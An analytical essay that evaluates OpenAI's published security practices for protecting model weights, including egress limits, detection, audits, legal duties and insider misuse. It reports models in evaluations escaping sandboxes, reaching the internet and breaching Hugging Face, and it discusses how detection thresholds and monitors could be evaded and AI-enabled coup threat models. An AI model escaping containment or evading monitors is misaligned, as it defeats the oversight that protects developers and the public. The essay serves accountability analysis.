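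In *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training*, Campbell (2026) reported on 23 October that OpenAI would go further and no longer let frontier models use the internet during training. By 18 November, OpenAI was describing this as its current practice. EconoTimes, summarizing OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, reports that models train without live internet access, in isolated computing environments and behind network barriers. OpenAI also has teams of its models try to breach those barriers, and it does not claim that they are impenetrable.

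For frontier training, this rule is stricter than the one from 2024. The 2024 allowlist permits some outside connections, so an auditor who finds one has to check whether OpenAI approved it. As OpenAI has stated the new rule, any live connection between a frontier model in training and the internet would be a violation.

The change also removes an apparent conflict in the older arrangement. In its August account, OpenAI mentions research runs with tools that could access the internet. A web search tool has to fetch pages from many sites, which is hard to reconcile with an allowlist of "specific predefined Internet targets". OpenAI doesn't explain how its tools worked, but a job may have contacted a single approved service that fetched pages for it. The job would then have obeyed the allowlist while indirectly exchanging data with much of the web. Without live access, a model can still practice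 searching on saved copies of web pages, and no request has to leave the environment.

However, the 2026 rule is narrower than OpenAI's 2024 claim, since it covers frontier models during training rather than all traffic leaving the research environment. The clusters run other software, some of which probably still needs outside connections, so OpenAI presumably still has an allowlist. EconoTimes also reports that once a model passes its safety tests, employees can use it outside the research environment with access to the internet and company systems.

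In hindsight, the 2024 design gave research jobs more routes out of the network than frontier training needed. That was a reasonable compromise when a job was much more likely to need a dataset from an outside website than to contain a model capable of attacking the network. But the risk an open route poses to model weights depends heavily on how much data it can carry. OpenAI's August account and EconoTimes' summary of its November account describe new limits on which programs can reach the internet, but neither mentions a limit on how much data can leave over an approved route.

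## Detection, testing and outside audits

If a thief finds a route that can carry the weights out, OpenAI has to notice before the copying finishes. It relies on what it calls a "mosaic of detective controls", which outsiders can't test because OpenAI withholds the details.

Detective controls reveal misuse rather than blocking it as a permission check does. Most detection starts with a log, such as a record of every time an account reads from weights storage. Software searches the log for unusual activity, such as a researcher who normally reads a few gigabytes a day reading a terabyte, and alerts someone. That person must decide whether the activity is a theft or an unusual experiment.

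### The argument over secrecy

There is a good case for keeping the detection rules secret. If an intruder knew that reading 500 gigabytes in a day set off an alert, they would read 400 to avoid it. A decoy file that raises an alarm when anyone opens it is useless once intruders know its name. Secrecy also slows down an intruder who can't tell how much copying is safe, which gives defenders more time.

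But a reader could learn a lot about the quality of OpenAI's detection without seeing any of its rules:

| What OpenAI could disclose | How much it would help an intruder | Who could safely see it |
|---|---|---|
| The share of weights storage where it logs every read | Very little, as a single percentage | The public |
| How long it keeps the logs | A little, since a thief could wait for the records to expire before using the copy | The public |
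| How quickly a person reviews an urgent alert, including at night | Very little if the time is short | The public |
| Who reviews alerts about the security team's own administrators | Very little | The public |
| The share of simulated thefts that its staff caught | Some, if the share is low | An auditor |
| The rules, thresholds and decoys | A lot | A few auditors, on site |

OpenAI could fairly object that such figures are harmless to publish only when they are good. A company that reported logging only half its weights storage would show thieves that they had a decent chance of going undetected. In that case, the company should show the figures to an auditor and fix the problem before publishing anything. But by the same reasoning, a company with good figures has less reason to hide them, so silence is slight evidence that the figures are poor. The evidence is only slight because companies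 also keep such figures private out of habit or on legal advice.

OpenAI has since disclosed more about detection. Its technical report on the Hugging Face incident lists detection measures that the company is adding to its research environment, including sensors on host machines, decoys that act as tripwires, and automated probes that check whether other controls still work. The report also describes monitoring approved outgoing connections for signs of theft and unusual volumes of data. It gives no thresholds or locations, so the list is of little use to an intruder. OpenAI presents these measures as changes made after the incident, so they are weak evidence of what the "mosaic" contained in 2024.

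### Logs and alerts in 2026

In its August 2026 post, OpenAI writes that it is improving its ability to collect and monitor security logs, but it gives no figures. According to the technical report, OpenAI was "establishing a consistent baseline" of monitoring across its research environments, covering identity and access, networking, and the control plane, which administrators use to configure clusters and cloud services.

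Monitoring was probably uneven across OpenAI's research environments until then, since the company still needed to establish a consistent baseline. That is compatible with the 2024 claim, because a collection of detective controls can have gaps. But the gaps could have been serious, since the control-plane log is the obvious place to look for access that an administrator granted without going through AccessManager.

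In the August post, OpenAI also says it aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes after its monitoring system flags concerning activity. For the most serious alerts, the system pages the safety, security and research teams. If they can't establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. The monitoring must cover work including all reinforcement learning runs and evaluations with tools for models at least as capable as OpenAI's Sol model. OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds about 20% to the computing cost of running the monitored models.

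This system monitors what models do rather than security logs or staff access to storage, so the 30-minute aim doesn't indicate how quickly OpenAI would notice a dishonest employee. The example does show that OpenAI can publish the coverage and response times of a sensitive monitoring system without explaining how to evade it, and the company could do the same for the logs on its weights storage.

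Even a quick response may come too late if the connection is fast. Suppose OpenAI applied the same times to a suspicious transfer of weights, and an hour passed between the first sign of trouble and the pause. At 1 gigabit per second, a thief could send 450 gigabytes in that hour, nearly half of a one-terabyte file. At 1 megabyte per second, they could send 3.6 gigabytes, or less than 0.4% of it. The 30-minute clock starts only when the system surfaces the activity, which may be long after the transfer begins.

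Alerts help only if staff respond to them correctly. According to the OpenAI technical report, a monitoring tool flagged suspicious network scanning inside the research environment on 27 June 2026. Responders correctly traced the scanning to a model evaluation, but on-call staff advised them that they didn't need to stop the run. The following month, models in evaluations of the same kind broke out to the internet. OpenAI acknowledges that, in hindsight, some early signals could have triggered an earlier response.

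This is some of the best public evidence that OpenAI's detective controls exist, and that they can work without stopping anything. If software flags 90% of thefts and reviewers recognize half of those, the company stops at most 45%. Reviewers also have to find the real alerts among the false ones. If software checks 50,000 storage reads a day and wrongly flags one in a thousand, the team gets 50 false alarms a day, or more than 18,000 a year, and might never see a real theft.

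After the models breached Hugging Face, OpenAI estimated that its current chain-of-thought monitoring, which examines models' written reasoning and actions, would have paged the security team more than a day before the breach. The monitoring would be much less useful against a human thief, whose reasoning OpenAI couldn't read.

### Red teams and the unnamed penetration tester

A company can test its defenses by paying people to attack them. In a penetration test, specialists usually spend a few days or weeks looking for flaws in an agreed set of systems and trying to exploit them. A red team imitates a particular adversary and pursues a goal, such as copying a file, often without warning the staff who watch for intruders. The terms overlap in practice.

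OpenAI wrote in 2024 that it used internal and external red teams, and that "a leading third-party security consultancy", which it didn't name, had penetration tested its research environment. An auditor could easily confirm that the test took place by asking for the contract and the report, but OpenAI's statement would be true even if the testers had managed to copy model weights.

To judge the test, a reader would need to know several things that OpenAI left out:

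- **Date.** At three infrastructure changes a day, a test from six months earlier would predate about 550 of them.
- **Scope.** OpenAI describes having "a series of research environments" but refers to the test of its "research environment". The testers may have examined all of them or only one.
- **Starting point.** Testers who begin on the public internet learn about outside thieves. To learn about hijacked accounts and insiders, they need to begin with a researcher's login.
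- **Goal.** The testers may have tried to take model weights out, or they may have only listed flaws in individual machines.
- **Findings and fixes.** OpenAI doesn't disclose how many serious flaws the testers found, how many it fixed, or whether anyone tested the fixes.

Where testers start can matter more than their skill. As an invented example, suppose there is a 50% chance that an insider could get the weights out by some unknown route. If testers with a researcher's login would find such a route 60% of the time, a test that finds nothing lowers the chance to 29% ((0.5 × 0.4) / (0.5 × 0.4 + 0.5)). If testers who start from the internet would find it only 10% of the time, a test that finds nothing lowers the chance only to 47%, though the two reports might look equally reassuring.

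OpenAI also wrote that its internal red team tests "against our priorities". This is sensible because the company knows which systems matter most, but it means the team may never test a threat that management hasn't made a priority.

In its February 2025 update for the Paris summit, OpenAI (2025) again mentioned internal and external penetration testing of its training environments but gave no more detail. This time it also mentioned a bug bounty program, which pays outsiders who report flaws. Such programs are useful for software that outsiders can reach, but most outsiders can't connect to a private research cluster.

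By late 2026 OpenAI was disclosing more. On 2 November it named an outside security company, Cathedral, as a partner in its next internal "security sprint", in which researchers would use OpenAI's models to attack OpenAI's own systems. Outsiders can now at least look into Cathedral's experience and ties to OpenAI. The announcement also quotes praise from Cathedral's chief executive, but he gave it before the sprint began, so it isn't a test result.

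OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment*, published on 23 October, reports that OpenAI's own models, acting as a red team, found ways to escape hardened virtual machines, reach the internet by new paths, and communicate between tasks that were supposed to be isolated. This isn't independent evidence, because OpenAI ran the test and chose what to report. But a company has little reason to invent embarrassing findings, and these are much more informative than the 2024 sentence. They also show that a well-resourced attacker can find holes in defenses that OpenAI is still strengthening, which is a reason not to rely much on a single test from 2024 or earlier.

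After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI also brought in outside groups. According to the OpenAI technical report, the security company CrowdStrike helped validate key findings, while two AI safety research groups, METR and Redwood Research, assessed the models' behavior and were to publish their own report. A company has less control over an independent publication than over a consultant's private report, but the two groups were not studying how the weights were protected.

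### What the certificates cover

Security certifications offer another kind of outside check. In 2024, OpenAI was "exploring compliance regimes" for its research environment, including existing security standards combined with custom controls for AI. It thought it might later add standards from the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group, or NIST's guidance on developing AI software securely. OpenAI didn't claim that the research environment already met any standard.

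Two years later, OpenAI (2026) published its *Frontier Governance Framework* on 28 May to explain how its practices fit new AI laws. The framework, which covers model weights, lists SOC 2 Type II audits and ISO 27001 certification among the outside assessments that validate OpenAI's security controls.

In a SOC 2 report, an independent accounting firm assesses a company's controls over a particular system against criteria set by the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants. The company provides the description of the system and its controls. A Type I report covers whether the controls were suitably designed on one date. A Type II report also covers whether they worked over a period, often six to twelve months, which makes it much more useful for checking a rule like multi-party approval.

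Auditors often test a sample of cases, so they can miss rare failures. Suppose OpenAI granted access to weights 400 times in a year, and eight of those grants lacked the second approval. An auditor who checked 25 grants at random would miss all eight about 59% of the time. Software that compared every grant with its approvals would find them all.

ISO 27001 is an international standard for managing information security. A certification body checks that the company identifies its risks, chooses controls to deal with them, and regularly reviews whether the controls work. The certificate normally lasts three years, with smaller audits in between. A company can meet the standard while knowingly accepting some risks, so certification is better evidence of an orderly security program than of the strength of any one control.

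Both certificates depend heavily on scope, since a company can have one product examined or nearly everything it runs. OpenAI's framework doesn't give the scope, the auditor or the dates, and neither it nor the 2024 account makes clear whether the certificates cover the research environment or only the products customers use.

Some of the framework's wording suggests that the SOC 2 evaluations cover the research environment. OpenAI describes a single security program that protects model weights, training data and customer data, and cites the evaluations in support of it. But an evaluation can cover only part of a program. The weights of released models are also stored on the systems that serve customers, so an audit of ChatGPT alone could involve model weights. OpenAI also says the program is aligned with three related ISO standards on cloud services, personal data in public clouds, and privacy.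 These standards mostly concern companies that sell online services, which slightly favors the narrower reading.

OpenAI could say in one sentence whether the audits covered its research environment. An ISO 27001 certificate includes its scope, and a SOC 2 report includes a description of the system the auditors examined. A reader with both documents would also need to check the list of controls, because an audit could include the research environment without testing the rule that several people must approve access to weights.

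### New legal duties and the auditor pledge

When OpenAI published its account in June 2024, no AI-specific law required it to explain how it protected its weights, although general laws against deceiving customers and investors applied. California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act, in force since January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish and follow a framework that covers, among other things, how they secure unreleased weights against unauthorized modification or transfer by people inside or outside the company.

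The California law bans materially false or misleading statements about how a developer manages catastrophic risk or complies with its framework, except for statements that were reasonable and made in good faith. Only the state attorney general can sue, and the maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, which is small for a company of OpenAI's size.

The ban doesn't apply to the 2024 account, but it makes similar claims in the 2026 framework more credible, since OpenAI now risks a lawsuit if they are false. It also gives the company's lawyers a reason to prefer loose wording. A statement that two people outside the requester's team approve every grant of access would be easier to disprove than a statement that access controls include multi-party approval, which could be true despite many exceptions.

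The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI is voluntary, but companies can use it to show that they meet binding duties under the EU's AI Act, including adequate cybersecurity for their most capable models. OpenAI says its framework is the public summary of a safety and security framework under the code, so regulators should have a fuller version. The European Commission can fine companies that give false or misleading information in response to a formal request.

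Neither the California law nor the EU code gives the public a right to read penetration test reports or security logs:

| Evidence | What the public gets | Who can normally see more |
|---|---|---|
| The 2024 penetration test | A statement that it took place | OpenAI and the consultancy |
| SOC 2 Type II report | A statement that OpenAI has one | Customers who sign a confidentiality agreement |
| Framework under California law | The text, with redactions allowed for security and trade secrets | OpenAI, which must keep any redacted material for five years |
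| Framework under the EU code | A summary | The EU's AI Office |
| Audit under the White House accord | Nothing promised in press accounts | The company's board |

The White House accord of September 2026 is the newest of these arrangements. Mascellino's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (2026) describes it as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight. The companies design their own safety controls and then submit them to internal and independent external reviews, according to Hindustan Times' *Self-policing, internal checks* (2026). The Hitavada's *Tech giants vow to safeguard ‘super intelligence’* (2026) adds that boards of directors will independently review the auditors' reports.

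The accord originally had no deadlines. In early December, OpenAI and the five other signatories (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX) agreed to hire external auditors by 31 December 2026. They also agreed to have minimum internal standards in place by 31 January 2027, and to aim to have an independent board committee meet by then to review compliance. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, points out that there is no deadline for the auditors to finish. A company could therefore meet the auditor deadline by signing a contract on 31 December, before any testing had started.

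These auditors are also unlikely to examine how OpenAI protects its weights from theft. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* quotes the White House as saying the auditors will "monitor model safety". The companies promised internal controls to keep models from accessing computer systems in unexpected ways. An auditor could review model safety and these controls without checking who can read the stored weights.

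An auditor who tested the network barriers around models would also be testing part of OpenAI's 2024 claim about egress. To test the rest of the account, the auditor would need access to the storage settings, approval records and security logs. OpenAI could voluntarily grant this access in the audit contract. In its policy paper on cyber defense, OpenAI has already asked governments to require frontier developers to secure their systems and to support independent assessments.

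## What the post leaves out, above all about trusted insiders

The controls in OpenAI's 2024 account are meant to stop people from accessing or removing things they shouldn't have. But an employee can also do harm with a model they are authorized to use, without copying its weights, and OpenAI doesn't explain how it would detect this.

OpenAI covers the risk from its own staff in a single phrase, which credits AccessManager with reducing "unauthorized internal access". This leaves out employees and executives who misuse access they are authorized to have. OpenAI also doesn't say whether it logs the prompts that staff send to unreleased models, how long it keeps any logs, or who reads them.

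### A misuse that breaks none of the rules

Suppose a vice president at an AI lab oversees the testing of an unreleased model and wants to derail a state agency's investigation of the lab. She gives the model court filings, hearing transcripts and staff lists, then asks which officials would be easiest to discredit, what would embarrass each of them, and how to word anonymous complaints about them.

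She uses a version of the model that rarely refuses requests. Labs have a legitimate need for such versions in testing. In its April 2025 Preparedness Framework, OpenAI says it plans to test versions that show roughly the most a malicious user could get out of a model.

If the lab had all the controls in OpenAI's 2024 account, they would work as follows:

| Control | What happens |
|---|---|
| Sign-in checks | She logs in from her usual office on her own laptop, so nothing looks risky |
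| Expiring roles | Her role is current, and she renews it on time |
| Multi-party approval | Two colleagues approved her access because testing the model is her job |
| Kubernetes and gVisor | The model runs as an ordinary job and stays in its container |
| Storage permissions and private links | The job loads the weights normally, and she never opens the file |
| Egress allowlist | The answers reach her screen over the VPN, and no program contacts an unlisted host |
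| Detective controls | Unknown, because OpenAI withholds the details |

She has probably broken the company's code of conduct and perhaps the law, but none of the rules OpenAI describes. Those rules govern which resources a person can open, but her offense is how she intends to use the answers.

A limit on outgoing data wouldn't help either. If she collects 2,000 answers of 15 kilobytes each, they come to 30 megabytes, or 0.003% of a one-terabyte weights file. Even under a limit of 1 megabyte per second, they would take 30 seconds to send.

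### Why a few users could matter

In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that advanced AI could let a small group, or even one person, seize power in an established democracy. A coup normally needs the cooperation of many people, any of whom might refuse. Military and government leaders could replace those people with AI systems that are loyal only to the leaders. The heads of an AI project could build secret loyalties into systems that others later rely on. Senior people could also keep for themselves AI systems with superhuman abilities in hacking, persuasion or strategy, and use them to gain power until a coup became possible.

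Exclusive access is the danger that most resembles the vice president's case. An executive could exploit it more easily than a thief could, because the executive already has the model, the hardware and a plausible reason to use both.

Giving a model secret loyalties would require changing it rather than copying it. OpenAI requires more than one person to approve changes to infrastructure code, but its 2024 account describes no similar rule for training data or training code, which shape how the model behaves. OpenAI promises to protect weights from "compromise", which could include tampering by an authorized employee, but it describes no control aimed specifically at such tampering.

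*AI-Enabled Coups* is about AI that is more broadly capable than people. OpenAI's models were far from that in June 2024, and they could have given the vice president little that a good political consultant couldn't. So the post's omission of misuse by insiders mattered much less then than it does now.

In August 2026, OpenAI reported preliminary evidence that its upcoming Astra model might reach the "Critical" level for cybersecurity. One way a model can reach that level under the Preparedness Framework is by devising and carrying out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets, given only a high-level goal. The framework warns that such abilities "could lead to catastrophe from unilateral actors". By November, according to EconoTimes, OpenAI had rated two newer models, GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol, as Critical.

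Holding back a dangerous model protects the public from misuse by customers, but if staff can use the model in the meantime, it also lengthens the period in which only insiders have access. EconoTimes reports that OpenAI delayed models, including GPT-6.1 Astra, when it needed more time to meet its safety standards. The article doesn't say whether staff used GPT-6.1 Astra during the delay.

### Safeguards against the model rather than its user

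OpenAI's published policies require safeguards against misuse before outsiders can use a model with High cybersecurity capability, one level below Critical. Before large-scale internal use of such a model, they require safeguards against misalignment, which means a model acting against its developers' intentions. The vice president's model does exactly what she asks, so it isn't misaligned.

The Frontier Governance Framework of May 2026 has a similar gap. OpenAI applies its risk assessment to models that outsiders use. It also applies it "in some cases" to models that only staff use, but only for risks that come from circumventing oversight. OpenAI considers many risks of harmful manipulation, such as influence campaigns, best handled by measures like monitoring after deployment, but the vice president could have finished by then.

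The Preparedness Framework requires security planning to consider internal threats, including misuse of models. But it doesn't describe what OpenAI does to detect misuse by someone with permission to use a model.

OpenAI does monitor some internal use. *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct* (Tarre, 2026) describes a system that reviews agents' sessions after they end. The system uses OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Thinking model to check the agents' reasoning and tool use for behavior that conflicts with the user's intent or with internal security and compliance rules. It sends suspicious cases to people.

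The first test can't catch the vice president, because her intent is the problem. The second might, if the rules forbid what she is doing and the system checks her requests as well as the agent's actions. A review after the session would still come too late to keep the answers from her, though it could prevent the next session.

OpenAI made a broader claim in 2026, quoted on a page from the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, a member of the US Congress. The company said it had "universal monitoring for risky actions and misalignment" across Astra's agentic applications, in which the model acts through tools. In November, according to EconoTimes, OpenAI said it monitored most internal and external uses of its models, including all internal uses involving tools. The vice president only pastes in text and reads the replies, which requires no tools, so her conversation could fall outside the monitoring.

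OpenAI has said little about monitoring what its staff do with its models, although it has become much more open about monitoring the models' behavior.

### What a log of prompts could catch

Misuse usually leaves more traces than theft because it takes repeated prompts. Suppose 40 of the vice president's 2,000 prompts are plainly improper. If reviewers read a random 1% of all prompts, they have a 33% chance of reading at least one of the 40 (1 − 0.99⁴⁰). If they read 5%, the chance is 87%.

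At a lab where 3,000 people each send 50 prompts a day, a 1% sample would be 1,500 prompts a day. At a minute per prompt, reading them would take about three people working full time. Software could reduce the work by doing a first pass.

Reviewing prompts has drawbacks. The logs would contain some of the company's most valuable research ideas, so they would need strong protection too. Researchers might avoid legitimate questions about weapons or hacking if they expected to have to explain them. The vice president could also break her project into requests that each look harmless.

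It also matters whom the reviewers work for. If they report to the vice president, or to someone who depends on her, a suspicious prompt may not reach anyone independent of her. The Safety and Security Committee of OpenAI's board is the obvious body to receive reports about senior leaders. Under the Preparedness Framework, it can require reports from the company's leadership, and the board can reverse leadership's decisions. The internal Safety Advisory Group is less suitable because the leadership appoints its members and can make decisions without it. OpenAI doesn't say whether the committee receives information about how executives use unreleased models.

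OpenAI could fairly reply that it set out in 2024 to describe infrastructure, not staff conduct. That is a good reason to leave out disciplinary policy and codes of conduct, but a weaker one for leaving out prompt logs, which are part of the infrastructure. OpenAI could have said in one sentence whether the systems that serve its internal models save prompts.

Other industries that handle dangerous things, such as pathogen laboratories, limit internal use as well as access. Unreleased models were not obviously in the same category in June 2024, but a model rated Critical for hacking is much closer to it.

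### Other missing subjects

OpenAI doesn't say how many people can access the weights, which matters even if each of them is very trustworthy. Suppose each person has a 1 in 2,000 chance of deciding to steal the weights in a given year, and they decide independently. The chance that at least one of them does is 2.5% with 50 people, 22% with 500, and 63% with 2,000. OpenAI would also need a separate count of the people who can use an unreleased model but can't read its weights, who are probably a larger group. Neither later framework gives either number.

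The 2024 account doesn't discuss staff screening. OODA Loop reported in 2025 that OpenAI had introduced "enhanced vetting of staff", and the 2026 framework states that OpenAI screens employees and contractors, but not what the screening covers or whether OpenAI repeats it. A check at hiring wouldn't reveal that an engineer ran into debt or was approached by a foreign government three years later.

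OpenAI's description of its controls also leaves out the guards, locks and cameras at the data centers. The Decoder reports that by mid-2025 data centers had stricter entry rules. In the 2026 framework, OpenAI mentions access controls and inspections at the sites that host its systems. The 2024 omission is understandable because the account covers software running on rented machines, but readers still can't tell who can enter the building or remove a disk.

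Microsoft, which owns the machines, has its own administrators. OpenAI wrote in May 2024 that unauthorized cloud engineers must not be able to reach the weights, but its June account doesn't describe any control that stops them. The 2026 framework's entry on insider threats covers "employees and contractors", and it's unclear whether a Microsoft administrator is either.

The 2024 account doesn't mention senior leaders, so it is unclear whether the approval rules apply to them or who would examine their use of a model.

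The account also covers only the research environment. Weights on the systems that serve customers are secret and worth stealing too, unless the company has published them. Some unreleased models also leave the research environment, because employees can now use them elsewhere after testing. The 2024 rules for "storage in the research environment" may not apply to weights outside it.

### The 2023 break-in

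In its 2024 account, OpenAI didn't mention any past security incidents, although it had suffered one the year before. The New York Times reported on 4 July 2024, about a month after the post appeared, that a hacker had entered the company's internal messaging systems in early 2023. A Reuters summary in Carrier Management (2024) adds that, according to two people familiar with the incident, the hacker took details from an online forum where employees discussed the design of OpenAI's latest technologies.

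Fortune (2024) and Carrier Management report that OpenAI executives told employees and the board about the breach in April 2023 but did not tell the public. Paganini (2024) reports in *Hackers stole OpenAI secrets in a 2023 security breach* that the company also didn't notify law enforcement, because the hacker hadn't stolen any information about customers or partners.

The break-in doesn't contradict the 2024 account. The hacker reportedly never got into the systems where OpenAI builds and keeps its models, and Paganini adds that the hacker didn't reach source code. That is slightly encouraging about the barriers around the weights, but the reports don't say whether the hacker tried to get past them, so this doesn't show that they withstood an attack.

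The incident is more relevant to algorithmic secrets, which OpenAI wanted its research infrastructure to protect. The hacker found some in a chat system, where none of the architecture described in the post would have helped. Restricting who can discuss a project would have been more useful. By 2025, according to The Decoder, OpenAI was doing this and called it "information tenting". For example, only staff cleared for the o1 project could discuss the model with the people building it.

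OpenAI's reason for not reporting the break-in would also apply to a theft of weights. A weights file need not contain anything about customers or partners, so by that test alone OpenAI could keep the theft secret. The 2026 framework is better on this point. In it, OpenAI says it will report incidents to the authorities where the law requires it and consider other kinds of outreach, though it doesn't promise to tell the public.

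OpenAI wrote the account partly to help other labs. A description of how someone had broken in, and what the company changed afterwards, might have helped them more than another list of controls, although engineering notes don't normally cover a company's past break-ins.

### The frameworks of 2025 and 2026

OpenAI has since described its security in two policy documents. The Preparedness Framework of April 2025 includes security practices for models with High capability. The Frontier Governance Framework of May 2026 has a short table of protections, which it calls non-exhaustive. These documents fill several of the gaps in the 2024 account but are vaguer about some things that the 2024 account stated clearly.

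| Subject | June 2024 account | April 2025 framework | May 2026 framework |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encryption | Not mentioned for weights | One of several layers | Weights encrypted in storage and in transit |
| Multi-factor authentication | Not mentioned | Required for employees | An example of an access control |
| Logs of access | "Auditability" is an objective | OpenAI must log and review access | "Detailed logging" is an example |
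| Several approvers for weights | Required for sensitive weights | Access "may require additional approvals" | An example |
| Expiring access | Yes, for sensitive resources | Regular audits and reviews instead | Regular reviews of interface access |
| Outgoing traffic | Denied unless the destination is on a list | "Network segmentation and controls" | "Restricted egress by default" |
| Staff screening | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Employees and contractors |
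| Physical security | Not mentioned | One of several layers | Access controls and inspections |
| Interface access to unreleased models | Not mentioned | Not mentioned separately | Authorized staff only, with rate limits |

OpenAI's wording of the approval rule weakened with each document. In 2024, it wrote that several people had to approve access to sensitive weights. In 2025, it wrote that access "may" need additional approvals, and in 2026 it listed multi-party approval as one of three examples after "e.g.". OpenAI may well have kept the original rule throughout, but if it ever granted access with one approver, that would contradict only the 2024 wording. Readers can't combine the firmest sentence from each document into one set of promises, because the sentences describe different years.

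It is also slightly unclear whether the 2025 practices are requirements or examples. They are in an appendix headed "illustrative", with a warning not to treat its safeguards as a definitive list. But the part on security includes the sentence "We will require the following practices", and the main text refers to that part as the standard for High models. It is therefore more reasonable to read the practices as requirements.

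In its April 2025 text, OpenAI had not yet specified security controls for Critical models, and said it would halt further development of any such model until it had. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that OpenAI was rewriting its safety rules that August, so the 2025 text is not a reliable guide to how the company protects its newest models.

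The 2026 framework comes closest to addressing the vice president's case. It has an entry on "interface access" to unreleased model parameters, which seems to mean working with a model through software instead of handling its file. OpenAI says it restricts this access to authorized personnel, regularly reviews the access controls and limits the rate of use.

A rate limit could stop someone from quickly extracting a lot of information from a model, but it probably wouldn't affect the vice president. She is among the authorized personnel, and her 2,000 answers, spread over 20 eight-hour working days, come to fewer than 13 an hour.

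OpenAI hedges its description of the monitoring that might catch the vice president. Access is "subject to monitoring", which doesn't mean that anyone monitors it. The provisioning of access "may be monitored and logged", which would be true even if OpenAI logged none of it. Provisioning is also only the step in which someone receives access, so a complete log would show that she got access to the model in March, but not what she asked it in April.

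The entry on insider threats is firmer. OpenAI screens and trains its staff, and watches for "anomalous activity" to identify risks early. None of the three documents comes closer to describing the insider threat program the company promised in 2023. But this monitoring works best against people whose behavior changes, and a vice president who has used the model heavily every day since testing began may look normal.

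Overall, the 2026 framework covers more subjects than the 2024 account, but most of its claims are no easier to check. Encryption is the main exception. OpenAI says without qualification that it encrypts weights in storage and in transit, so one unencrypted copy of an unreleased model would refute the claim. The 2024 account is easier to test on approvals, expiring access and outgoing traffic. (The framework also promises incident response "27/7/365", a slip that suggests nobody read the table very closely.)

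The 2026 framework does have one practical advantage. OpenAI says it will assess the framework at least once a year and publish a justification for any material update within 30 days, so readers should be able to see when OpenAI changes a promise and why.

Outsiders can also check OpenAI's promise, in its 2025 framework, to periodically publish summaries of security findings, fixes and key metrics from its audits. The 2026 framework, published 13 months later, mentions audits but gives no findings or metrics. OpenAI did publish some findings from its own red team that October.

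### From Azure to several clouds

The 2024 account has no comparable arrangement for updates, and part of it is now out of date. OpenAI wrote that its research architecture was "built on Azure". By June 2026, a job advertisement described an OpenAI team that protects model weights, customer data and critical systems "across multiple cloud environments". OpenAI has not revised the account to say which of these environments it still describes.

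Some of the controls could move to another cloud without much change. Kubernetes and gVisor run on many kinds of machines, and OpenAI could extend AccessManager to other providers. But the storage rule requires authentication and authorization "through Azure" to read the weights, and a copy on Amazon's cloud would normally be subject to Amazon's permission system instead. OpenAI might protect that copy just as well, but the 2024 account would provide no evidence of it.

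The advertisement doesn't show that research weights are on every cloud. OpenAI might keep them on Azure and use the others for customer data, or for models it has already released. If it does keep research weights on three clouds, the account's storage rule now covers only one of them, and administrators at two more companies might be able to reach the weights.

OpenAI presented the account as a snapshot, so none of this makes it false. But the page is still public, and a reader who finds it today could easily assume it describes all of OpenAI's research storage. A dated note at the top could prevent that mistake.
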